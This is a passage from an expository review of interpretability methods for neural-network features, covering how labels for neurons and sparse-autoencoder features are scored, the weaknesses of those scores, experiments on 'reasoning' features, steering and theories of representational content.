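- *recall* = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|, the share of the active pictures to which the label applies
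- *precision* = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|, the share of the pictures with the label on which the neuron fires
- *intersection over union* (IoU) = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|, the number of pictures in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them

The terms "recall" and "precision" are easy to confuse. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the ground truth that the label should predict. Other researchers treat the neuron as a classifier and the label as the ground truth, which swaps the meanings of the two terms. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used "precision" for what is called recall here. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires checking their formulas.

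The last row of the table adds a label that is not in the original example.

| Label | Pictures it applies to | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 dogs | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 2 dogs, 1 cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | all 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not a wild animal | 2 dogs, 1 cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU among the original four labels, but "not a wild animal" has one too, so IoU doesn't single out "pet".

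#### Why coextensive labels tie

The tie between "pet" and "not a wild animal" doesn't depend on the choice of measure. In the order dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo, the lists are:

*c*(pet) = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

*c*(not a wild animal) = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

Both *a* and *c* are the same for the two labels, so the score *M(a, c)* is the same for every measure *M*. This also holds if *a* contains exact activations instead of ones and zeros, because the neuron's activations don't change with the label. In general, any two labels that apply to the same inputs in the probing set get the same score. This is why the complement reading of a dog feature ties with "dog" in any collection of dogs, cats and birds.

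Ties are common with small probing sets. Six pictures allow only 2⁶, or 64, different lists of ones and zeros, so among any 65 labels at least two must tie. A larger probing set allows more lists, but it separates two particular labels only if it includes an input that fits one but not the other. A picture of a teapot would separate "pet" from "not a wild animal".

Even then, the difference in score could be tiny. Suppose the probing set has 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show pets, 8,999 show wild animals and one shows a teapot, and the neuron fires only on the pets. "Pet" has an IoU of 1, and "not a wild animal" has an IoU of 1,000/1,001, or 0.999. If 500 of the wild animal pictures showed teapots instead, the same neuron would score 1,000/1,501, or 0.67, for "not a wild animal". The first score is high mostly because the set has so few teapots.

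Scoring a label on new inputs doesn't solve this problem if they come from the same source. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate inputs for writing and scoring a label, because the label might otherwise fit chance patterns in the few examples the labeller saw. But if the whole collection contains no teapots, the new inputs won't contain any either.

A person or a language model can prefer one of two labels that cover the same pictures because they read the labels differently. A model might accept a cat on a garden wall as a pet but hesitate over whether it is "not a wild animal", and so give "pet" a higher score. The difference in scores would be evidence about how the model reads the two phrases, not about the neuron. Most people would also prefer "pet" because it is shorter and more natural. "Pet" may be a sensible guess about how the neuron will respond to new pictures, but the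 neuron's responses to these six don't support it over the alternative.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A good measure should at least give a correct label a higher score than one that applies to too few or too many inputs in the probing set. Oikarinen and colleagues devised a test for each problem. The *missing-labels test* takes a correct label and removes it from a random half of the inputs to which it applies. The *extra-labels test* adds the label to random other inputs until it applies to twice as many as before.

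They tried 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models, and on idealised neurons that matched a property perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every version of both tests. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell by more than this threshold. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the label and the neuron agree.

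| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Correlation, with half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC. The F1-score combines precision and recall into one number, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over a range of thresholds. Two other measures gave inconclusive results, and the remaining 11 failed.

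Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 200 of 100,000 inputs, and a label applies to exactly those 200. If someone adds the label to 200 other inputs, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.8%, because the label and the feature still agree on 99,800 inputs.

Bills and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both sampled inputs in the way shown in the last row of the table. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method, they took 25 inputs from those with the highest activations and 25 at random. In the example above, each random input has about a 0.2% chance of being one of the 200 with a wrongly added label. The chance that at least one of the 25 is among them is 1 − 0.998²⁵, or about 5%, so the score usually would not change.

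Recall is still popular partly because people can calculate it by looking only at the inputs that activate the feature. Most other measures also require judgements about the many inputs that don't. One alternative that takes less work is to generate pictures from the label and see whether they activate the feature. But researchers often count every picture in the original collection as a negative example, even those that show a dog when the label is "dog". They then have to use measures that tolerate these errors, which favour labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest calculating precision from generated pictures and recall from existing ones, then combining the two in an F1-score.

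Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct labels they knew, most of them in the final layer of a classifier. They scored each measure on how consistently it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 and recall 0.67. This is useful evidence about the measures, but the researchers caution that features in hidden layers may behave differently. Output neurons have correct labels because annotators supplied them, whereas a feature that nobody named may not have a single correct label.

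A measure can pass both tests and still fail to separate coextensive labels. Each test changes *c*, the list of inputs to which the label applies, but "pet" and "not a wild animal" have the same list, so no measure of this form can separate them. Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum standard.

### Harder negatives

Researchers can make a scoring test harder by choosing inactive examples that resemble the active ones. Many tests use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1.

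Suppose a feature fires only on text about dogs, and its label is "animals". A language model that uses this label will say yes to every active example. If it also says yes to a share *q* of the inactive examples, then

*AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2*

If 1% of random inactive passages mention other animals, the label scores 0.995, and hardly anyone would notice that it is too broad. If 80% of the inactive passages are about cats, horses and wolves, the label scores 0.6.

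Delisle and Tan made such a comparison on SAEs for eight language models. For each feature, they collected up to 50 active examples, up to 50 random inactive examples, and up to 50 harder inactive examples in which another feature with a similar direction in the SAE fired. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, each scored the labels that the other had written.

For randomly chosen features in ordinary SAEs, average scores were between 0.70 and 0.83 with random inactive examples, but between 0.64 and 0.71 with the harder ones. The average fell for all eight language models, whichever of the two wrote the labels. The largest drop was for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.83 to 0.68. Many of these labels therefore seem to describe a group of similar features better than they describe the individual feature.

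An overly broad label is the most natural explanation for a low score, but gaps in the feature's activity can also cause one. Kim and colleagues discuss *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to track a property but doesn't fire on some arbitrary exceptions because another feature fires instead. For example, a dog feature might not fire on terriers because a terrier feature does. Passages about terriers would then be among the harder examples, and the label "dogs" would score lower because it applies to them. It isn't clear that the label is wrong, since one could say either that the feature stands for dogs and misses terriers or that it stands for dogs other than terriers.

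The score also depends on which model writes the label and which one uses it. In a separate test, Delisle and Tan examined the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions. For GPT-2, with random inactive examples, the average score was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral rated the passages, which is slightly worse than guessing. When Qwen and Mistral swapped roles, the average for the same features was 0.67.

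Harder examples are a better test because they include cases where a broad label and a narrow one differ. But Delisle and Tan took all their examples from Wikipedia articles, so two labels that apply to exactly the same passages in those articles will score equally on the harder examples too. The method also finds a contrast only if the SAE has a similar feature that provides it. If no feature responds to wolves, for instance, the method won't single out passages about wolves to test a dog label.

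### High scores in untrained networks

A label can score well even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In many cases, the labels for the random networks' features scored about as well as those for the trained networks' features.

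As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so "dog" had no consistent representation from one sentence to the next. Labels for those features scored close to chance. A high score therefore requires a stable relation between the text and the activations, but that relation can exist without training.

A simple model shows how such a relation can survive random weights. Suppose a few independent causes *z* produce the input *x*, each along its own direction, so that *x = Dz*. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

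*Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z*

The result is still a combination of the same few causes, but along different directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to preserve or even increase the sparsity in toy experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results for language models.

The features of the random networks did tend to be simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that in random networks it was often concentrated on one or a few. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. For instance, a random network might have a feature that fires on the token "dog" but not on "poodle" or "puppy". The label "mentions of dogs" would still score well if none of the inactive examples contained "poodle" or "puppy", even though "the word 'dog'"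 would be a better description.

The result shows that a label may correctly describe when a feature fires even if the network was never trained, and so training gave the feature no function. On theories that derive content from training, a feature can therefore score well for "dog" without having any content that concerns dogs.

Trained and random networks are sometimes easier to tell apart. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for a one-layer network. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because many meaningful properties of text, such as the presence of a rare word, are already sparse in the input.

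Heap and colleagues argue that average label scores are not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more. They recommend routinely running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network. If a dog label scores 0.8 in the trained network and comparable labels score 0.79 in the copy, the score is no evidence that training produced a dog detector.

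## Experiments that separate rival labels

Two labels that apply to the same inputs in a probing set get the same score on any measure. To choose between them, a researcher has to find or build an input that fits only one label and check whether the feature fires on it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, describes a feature in the language model Llama 3.1 with the label "references to coffee". The feature also fires on "coffin", which contains the letters "coff" but has nothing to do with the drink. Translation allows the opposite test, because the Japanese word for coffee keeps the meaning without those letters. A different coffee feature in the same model fired on coffee words in German and Japanese versions of an English passage, so English spelling can't explain its response.

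For image classifiers, researchers can generate pictures to test rival labels. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose labels for a neuron and an image generator to draw five pictures for each label. They chose the label whose pictures activated the neuron most. For one neuron, the process began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". They also edited photographs to remove only the object named in the label. Removing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to almost nothing, and removing a steam train did the same for another, although the rest of each scene remained. A failed test is hard to interpret because the editing model sometimes leaves the object in place or adds stray marks.

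Choosing the label with the highest average activation also favours narrow labels, just as Rupert's measure favours "spaniel" over "dog". "Hen" can score higher than "chicken" even if the neuron also responds strongly to cockerels. A better test includes pictures that resemble the target without being examples of it. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) applies this idea to the human brain, using pictures of things that often accompany a concept.

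### Features for "reasoning"

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering a question. Several groups have found SAE features that are more active on such text than on other text, and have called them reasoning features. But written reasoning has a typical vocabulary, such as "wait", "therefore" and "first, I need to", and a feature might respond to the vocabulary alone.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on six language models. They ran 22 configurations, which differ in the model, the layer, the collection of reasoning text or the method of ranking features. In each one, they took 1,000 pieces of reasoning text and 1,000 pieces of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation on each piece. They usually ranked the features by Cohen's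 *d*:

*d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on web text) / pooled standard deviation*

The top 100 features became the candidates. In the 14 main configurations, their average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they do distinguish the two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- *reasoning specificity*: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text
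- *non-spurious correlation*: it doesn't fire on other text merely because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning
- *semantic invariance*: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words

The ranking tests only specificity, because it compares texts that have both the reasoning and the phrases with texts that mostly have neither. Testing the other two criteria requires texts that have only the reasoning or only the phrases.

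| | Typical phrases | No typical phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | original reasoning text | paraphrases |
| No reasoning | web text with inserted phrases | ordinary web text |

#### Inserting tokens

For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few into web text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced other words with them. They also tried pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then recalculated *d* between 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, and classified each feature by its largest effect. The last column pools the 1,400 results from the main configurations.

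| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of results |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of at least 0.8, *p* < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8, *p* < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5, *p* < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or *p* of at least 0.05 | 26% |

In each main configuration, 45% to 90% of candidates were at least weakly token-driven. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. The lowest figures come from two Gemma-2 models, in which no more than 8% of candidates were in the strongest class.

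These percentages are based on how far the inserted words shifted activation, not on whether they made silent features fire. For bell-shaped distributions, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random text with insertions has a higher activation than a random text without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the insertions had no effect. Even at 0.8, the figure is only 71%. Among the 14 main configurations, the one with the lowest share of token-driven features used a layer of Gemma-3-12B. In that configuration, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. Words alone explain much of what these features respond to, but not all of it in this configuration.

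#### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the context-dependent features further. For each feature, the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about the pattern it detected, based on the texts that activated it most. The model then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds with five attempts at each.

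One feature fired on a passage that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and worked out how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away. It did not fire on a plainer version of the same subtraction, but it fired on an account of how someone "effectively" and "thoroughly" stocked a break room with coffee. Another feature fired on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, apparently because they said to treat the pieces "separately" and "individually".

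Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and it was highly confident about 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features that the researchers examined in the other eight configurations. The search could reject a good feature because of rare exceptions, since three successes in 50 attempts would be enough to end it. But the exceptions don't seem to have been rare. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, about three-quarters needed at most two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind.

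One weakness is that Gemini both wrote the tests and judged the results. Running the procedure on a feature already known to track an abstract property would help show whether any feature can pass. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one, tourists who want to reach a ruined temple must first cross a jungle and then a river. A reader could fairly call that reasoning about means and ends, in which case the feature fired correctly.

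#### Steering

*Steering* means changing a feature's activation while the network runs to see how the output changes. Ma and colleagues amplified the top three features from one configuration and tested the model on two sets of hard questions, AIME (mathematics) and GPQA (science).

| Correct answers | No steering | Feature 1053 amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
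| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but those on GPQA are not. Two of the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. None of the features improved performance, but this is weak evidence about what they represent, because steering a real reasoning feature too strongly could also disrupt the model. Ma and colleagues don't treat steering as a reliable test here, since just getting a model to write "wait" can raise its scores.

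### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why an SAE might find the vocabulary of reasoning and miss the reasoning. They represent the activations on a piece of reasoning text as

*h = a v₁ + b g*

Here *v₁* is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same strength *a*. The random vector *g* stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, with an independent normal distribution along each one, and *b g* has an average squared length of *b*². The SAE chooses the feature activations *z* that minimise

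*‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁*

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary, so the columns of *W* are exactly the *k* true directions, all at right angles to one another.

Because of the right angles, the SAE can solve the problem separately for each direction. If *h* extends a distance *x* along one of them, the best activation minimises *(x − z)² + λ|z|*. The solution moves *x* towards zero by *λ*/2, and makes it exactly zero if it was already within *λ*/2 of zero. The cue therefore loses a fixed amount, and its activation is *a − λ/2* as long as *a* is larger than *λ*/2. The varied part is divided into many small pieces, and most of them disappear. The theorem states that the expected squared length of what survives is at most

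*b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)*

and *φ* is the standard normal density. For a fixed *λ* and *b*, this bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and let *λ* be 0.4. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8 however many other directions there are. The exact formula in the proof gives these results for the varied part:

| Other directions | Typical size along each | Share of squared length that survives |
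|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% |

A second theorem gives a similar result for top-*k* SAEs. If 50 features can be active and the variation spreads over 10,000 directions, the SAE captures at most about 11% of that variation.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to reasoning only if the assumptions do. *v₁* doesn't have to be a word. If one direction were active whenever a network reasoned, that direction would take the cue's place in the theorem, and the SAE would keep it. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that a network represents differently each time, but it doesn't show that networks represent reasoning that way. It also describes the best activations for a given dictionary, not how an SAE learns its dictionary. Ma and colleagues call the model simplified and use it to motivate the experiments.

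### Whether a counterexample shows a mistake

When one of these features fires on instructions for ironing shirts, it may stand for a pattern of words and be firing correctly, or it may stand for reasoning and be firing in error. The experiment rules out the second explanation only if a reasoning feature would not fire in error this way, which raises the disjunction problem again.

Suppose a feature that stands for the phrases would fire on 90% of texts that have the phrases but no reasoning, and a feature that stands for reasoning would fire on only 5% of them. A single firing then multiplies the odds that the feature stands for the phrases rather than reasoning by 18. But if the network uses the phrases to recognise reasoning, a reasoning feature would also fire on 90% of these texts, and the odds would stay the same. To interpret the result, a researcher needs to know how often each kind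 of feature would misclassify such texts, and the test doesn't measure that.

Ma and colleagues use stricter criteria than some accounts of representation allow. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for representation: an activation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. A reasoning feature misrepresents when it fires in the absence of reasoning, so on Harding's account some false alarms are no reason to deny that the feature represents reasoning. *Representation in large language models* rejects the third condition, on the grounds that the same representation can lead to success or failure depending on the algorithm around it. Even without that condition, a mistake wouldn't show that the feature represents something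 else.

The label "planning phrases" predicts both the firing on the ironing instructions and the silence on the plain subtraction. Under the label "reasoning", the first is a false positive and the second is a false negative. This is an advantage for "planning phrases", but "reasoning, which the network recognises by planning phrases" makes the same predictions. The experiments are good evidence about what triggers the feature. If a feature's content is whatever triggers it, as on Neander's theory, they are also evidence about its content. On Millikan's theory, the content depends on what later layers use the feature for.

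For some purposes the choice doesn't matter. A developer who wants to monitor when a model is reasoning should not rely on a feature that misses plainly worded subtraction, whether the feature has the wrong content or has the right content but a high error rate.

### What a feature does to the output

Steering can provide evidence about what later layers do with a feature. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature that fires on "coffin" by giving the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they suppressed the feature. The object stayed the same and only the word changed, which is good evidence that the feature affects which word the model uses and not the subject.

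A feature's effects on the model's output can also reveal something that its inputs don't. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

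*VocabProj* and *TokenChange* label a feature from its effects. VocabProj applies the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token, directly to the feature's direction. TokenChange, the only one of the two that intervenes in the network, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. Another language model then turns each method's list of tokens into a label.

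One way to test a label is to steer the feature and two random features, then ask a language model which of the three sets of output matches the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of SAE features from the model Gemma-2, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time using labels from the most activating inputs, compared with 57% and 55% using labels from two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange. If the judge guessed whenever it couldn't tell, it recognised only about 24% of the features from the input labels and 35% from VocabProj. A second test measured how well labels predict what activates a feature, and there the input labels did better. Labels that combined inputs and outputs generally did best. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same two tests.

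The two kinds of label often disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features, counting only labels that had passed both tests:

- for 41%, the labels were similar
- for 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together
- for 23%, the output label was more general
- for 13%, they had no clear relation

A feature in the last group has two labels that each pass their tests. There may be no single content that accounts for both.

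#### When steering does nothing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term *output feature* for a feature whose effect on the output is easy to describe. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov contrast these with *input features*, which mainly register patterns in the input. They scored each feature for each role and found that few scored highly for both. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones. Removing features with low output scores made steering work two to three times better on a standard benchmark.

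A failed steering experiment is weak evidence against a label based on inputs. For example, one early feature fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it didn't make the model write about primary things. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the last word had been "primary". This is what one would expect from a feature that registers which word has just occurred. It looks like a failure only if a "primary" feature ought to produce the word "primary".

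Steering is more informative when two features otherwise seem equally good. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched a language model for a feature for Portuguese. Some chose a feature that made the model answer in fluent Portuguese when the researchers amplified it. Others chose features that correlated with Portuguese but had no such effect. Both kinds of feature may register Portuguese text, but only the first kind seems to control which language the model writes.

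Even when the input and output tests agree, they may not settle what a feature stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes editing a car's camera images to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, or to turn a green light red. Among the features that responded most to each edit, those whose activation rose also tended to increase braking when the researchers amplified them. This supports the view that the car uses these features to decide when to stop. But the car has to brake for a stop sign, a pedestrian and a red light, so the braking can't show which of them a feature stands for, or whether it stands for reasons to stop in general.

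#### One feature, several effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering one feature changes only one property. They generated sentences that varied in four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several kinds of SAE on two small language models. The correlational results looked good because most features were sensitive to only one of the four properties, although each property was spread over about ten features.

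They then took the feature that correlated best with each value of a property, such as past tense or positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest activation. They used a simple classifier on the model's final layer to measure how much the representation of every value changed. To measure a feature's *selectivity*, they divided its effect on its own value by the sum of its effects on the values of the other three properties. The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. For a feature about science, the other three properties have seven values in total, so a score of 0.25 would mean that those values changed 57% as much as science did, on average. A few features were much more selective.

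Interference between features doesn't explain these side effects. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of the effects of steering each one separately, and each feature changed several properties even when steered alone.

This shows that correlations with inputs are poor evidence of what steering will do. Its implications for content are less clear, because the disjunction problem also arises for outputs. A feature that changes both sentiment and tense might stand for a mixture of the two, or it might stand for sentiment and affect tense as a side effect. The network also never produces an activation of five times the maximum by itself. The sentences came from an artificial grammar and both models were small, so the side effects may differ in size elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest that Arad's distinction may partly explain the result, since the features that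 best detect a property in the input need not be the ones that control it in the output.

### What each experiment can separate

The same methods apply to the dog feature. The table lists a useful experiment for each family of rival readings.

| Rival to *dog* | New inputs | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the dog family | wolves and foxes | whether steering promotes "wolf" as much as "dog" |
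| Snout texture | a dog facing away, a snout on a mask | whether later layers also expect a tail and paws |
| Dog or distant fox | distant foxes | whether later layers treat the fox as a dog |
| Image of a dog | none, if the network receives only images | none within an image classifier |
| Neither cat nor bird | a teapot, a dog beside a cat | whether the network uses it to name dogs or to report that nothing matched |

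Experiments are most useful when a cue occurs in all the same examples as the class, as snouts might with dogs. A picture of a dog facing away keeps the dog but removes the snout, much as a paraphrase keeps the meaning but removes a word. A picture of a dog mask adds a snout without a dog, much like inserting a token into a text. If the feature fires on every mask and on no dog that faces away, then snouts trigger it, though this doesn't settle what it stands for.

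When the rival label is a broader kind or a disjunction, new inputs show which animals make the feature fire, but not which firings are mistakes. Measuring the feature's effects can help if later layers distinguish between the animals. If steering raises the "wolf" score as much as the "dog" score, that favours *member of the dog family*. Given the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found, a researcher should also check the score for an unrelated animal such as an otter. If no later layer distinguishes a fox from a dog, neither kind of experiment will separate *dog* from *dog or distant fox*.

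Tests of the complement reading should add or remove one thing at a time. Hesse and colleagues point out that replacing part of one picture with part of another also deletes what was there. If a feature starts to fire when a dog replaces a cat, the cause could be the dog's presence or the cat's absence. Adding a dog beside the cat, and separately erasing the cat, would distinguish the two.

Hesse and colleagues also show how easily a test can miss a network's use of a feature's absence as evidence. They trained a classifier on pictures of skin in which every benign case had a colourful patch and no malignant case did. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant cases without a patch, but only 17% when the researchers added one, so it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When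 they also discouraged it from using the patch as evidence *against* "malignant", it recognised 43% of the malignant cases with an added patch. With only two classes, evidence for one has the same effect on the probabilities as evidence against the other, which may be why correcting one score was not enough.

Experiments can partly separate the dog from other stages of the causal chain. A feature that responds to coffee in both English and Japanese doesn't stand for one spelling. A feature that responded to both photographs of dogs and the word "dog" wouldn't stand for one pattern of pixels, though it could still stand for "any image or description of a dog". In the self-driving experiment, the researchers added pedestrians to the images, not to the road, so the results fit both *pedestrian* and *image of a pedestrian*. A test with real pedestrians wouldn't separate these labels either if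 the camera produced the same pixels.

Some rival labels will survive any set of experiments. No input separates two properties that necessarily occur together, and no test on two networks with the same weights can reveal that they had different training histories. Some inputs will also always remain untested. If we assume that the feature makes no errors, ten untested pictures leave 1,024 (2¹⁰) different extensions that agree with every result so far, and testing one more picture halves that number. Without that assumption, even a complete record of when the feature fires would leave all the extensions possible.
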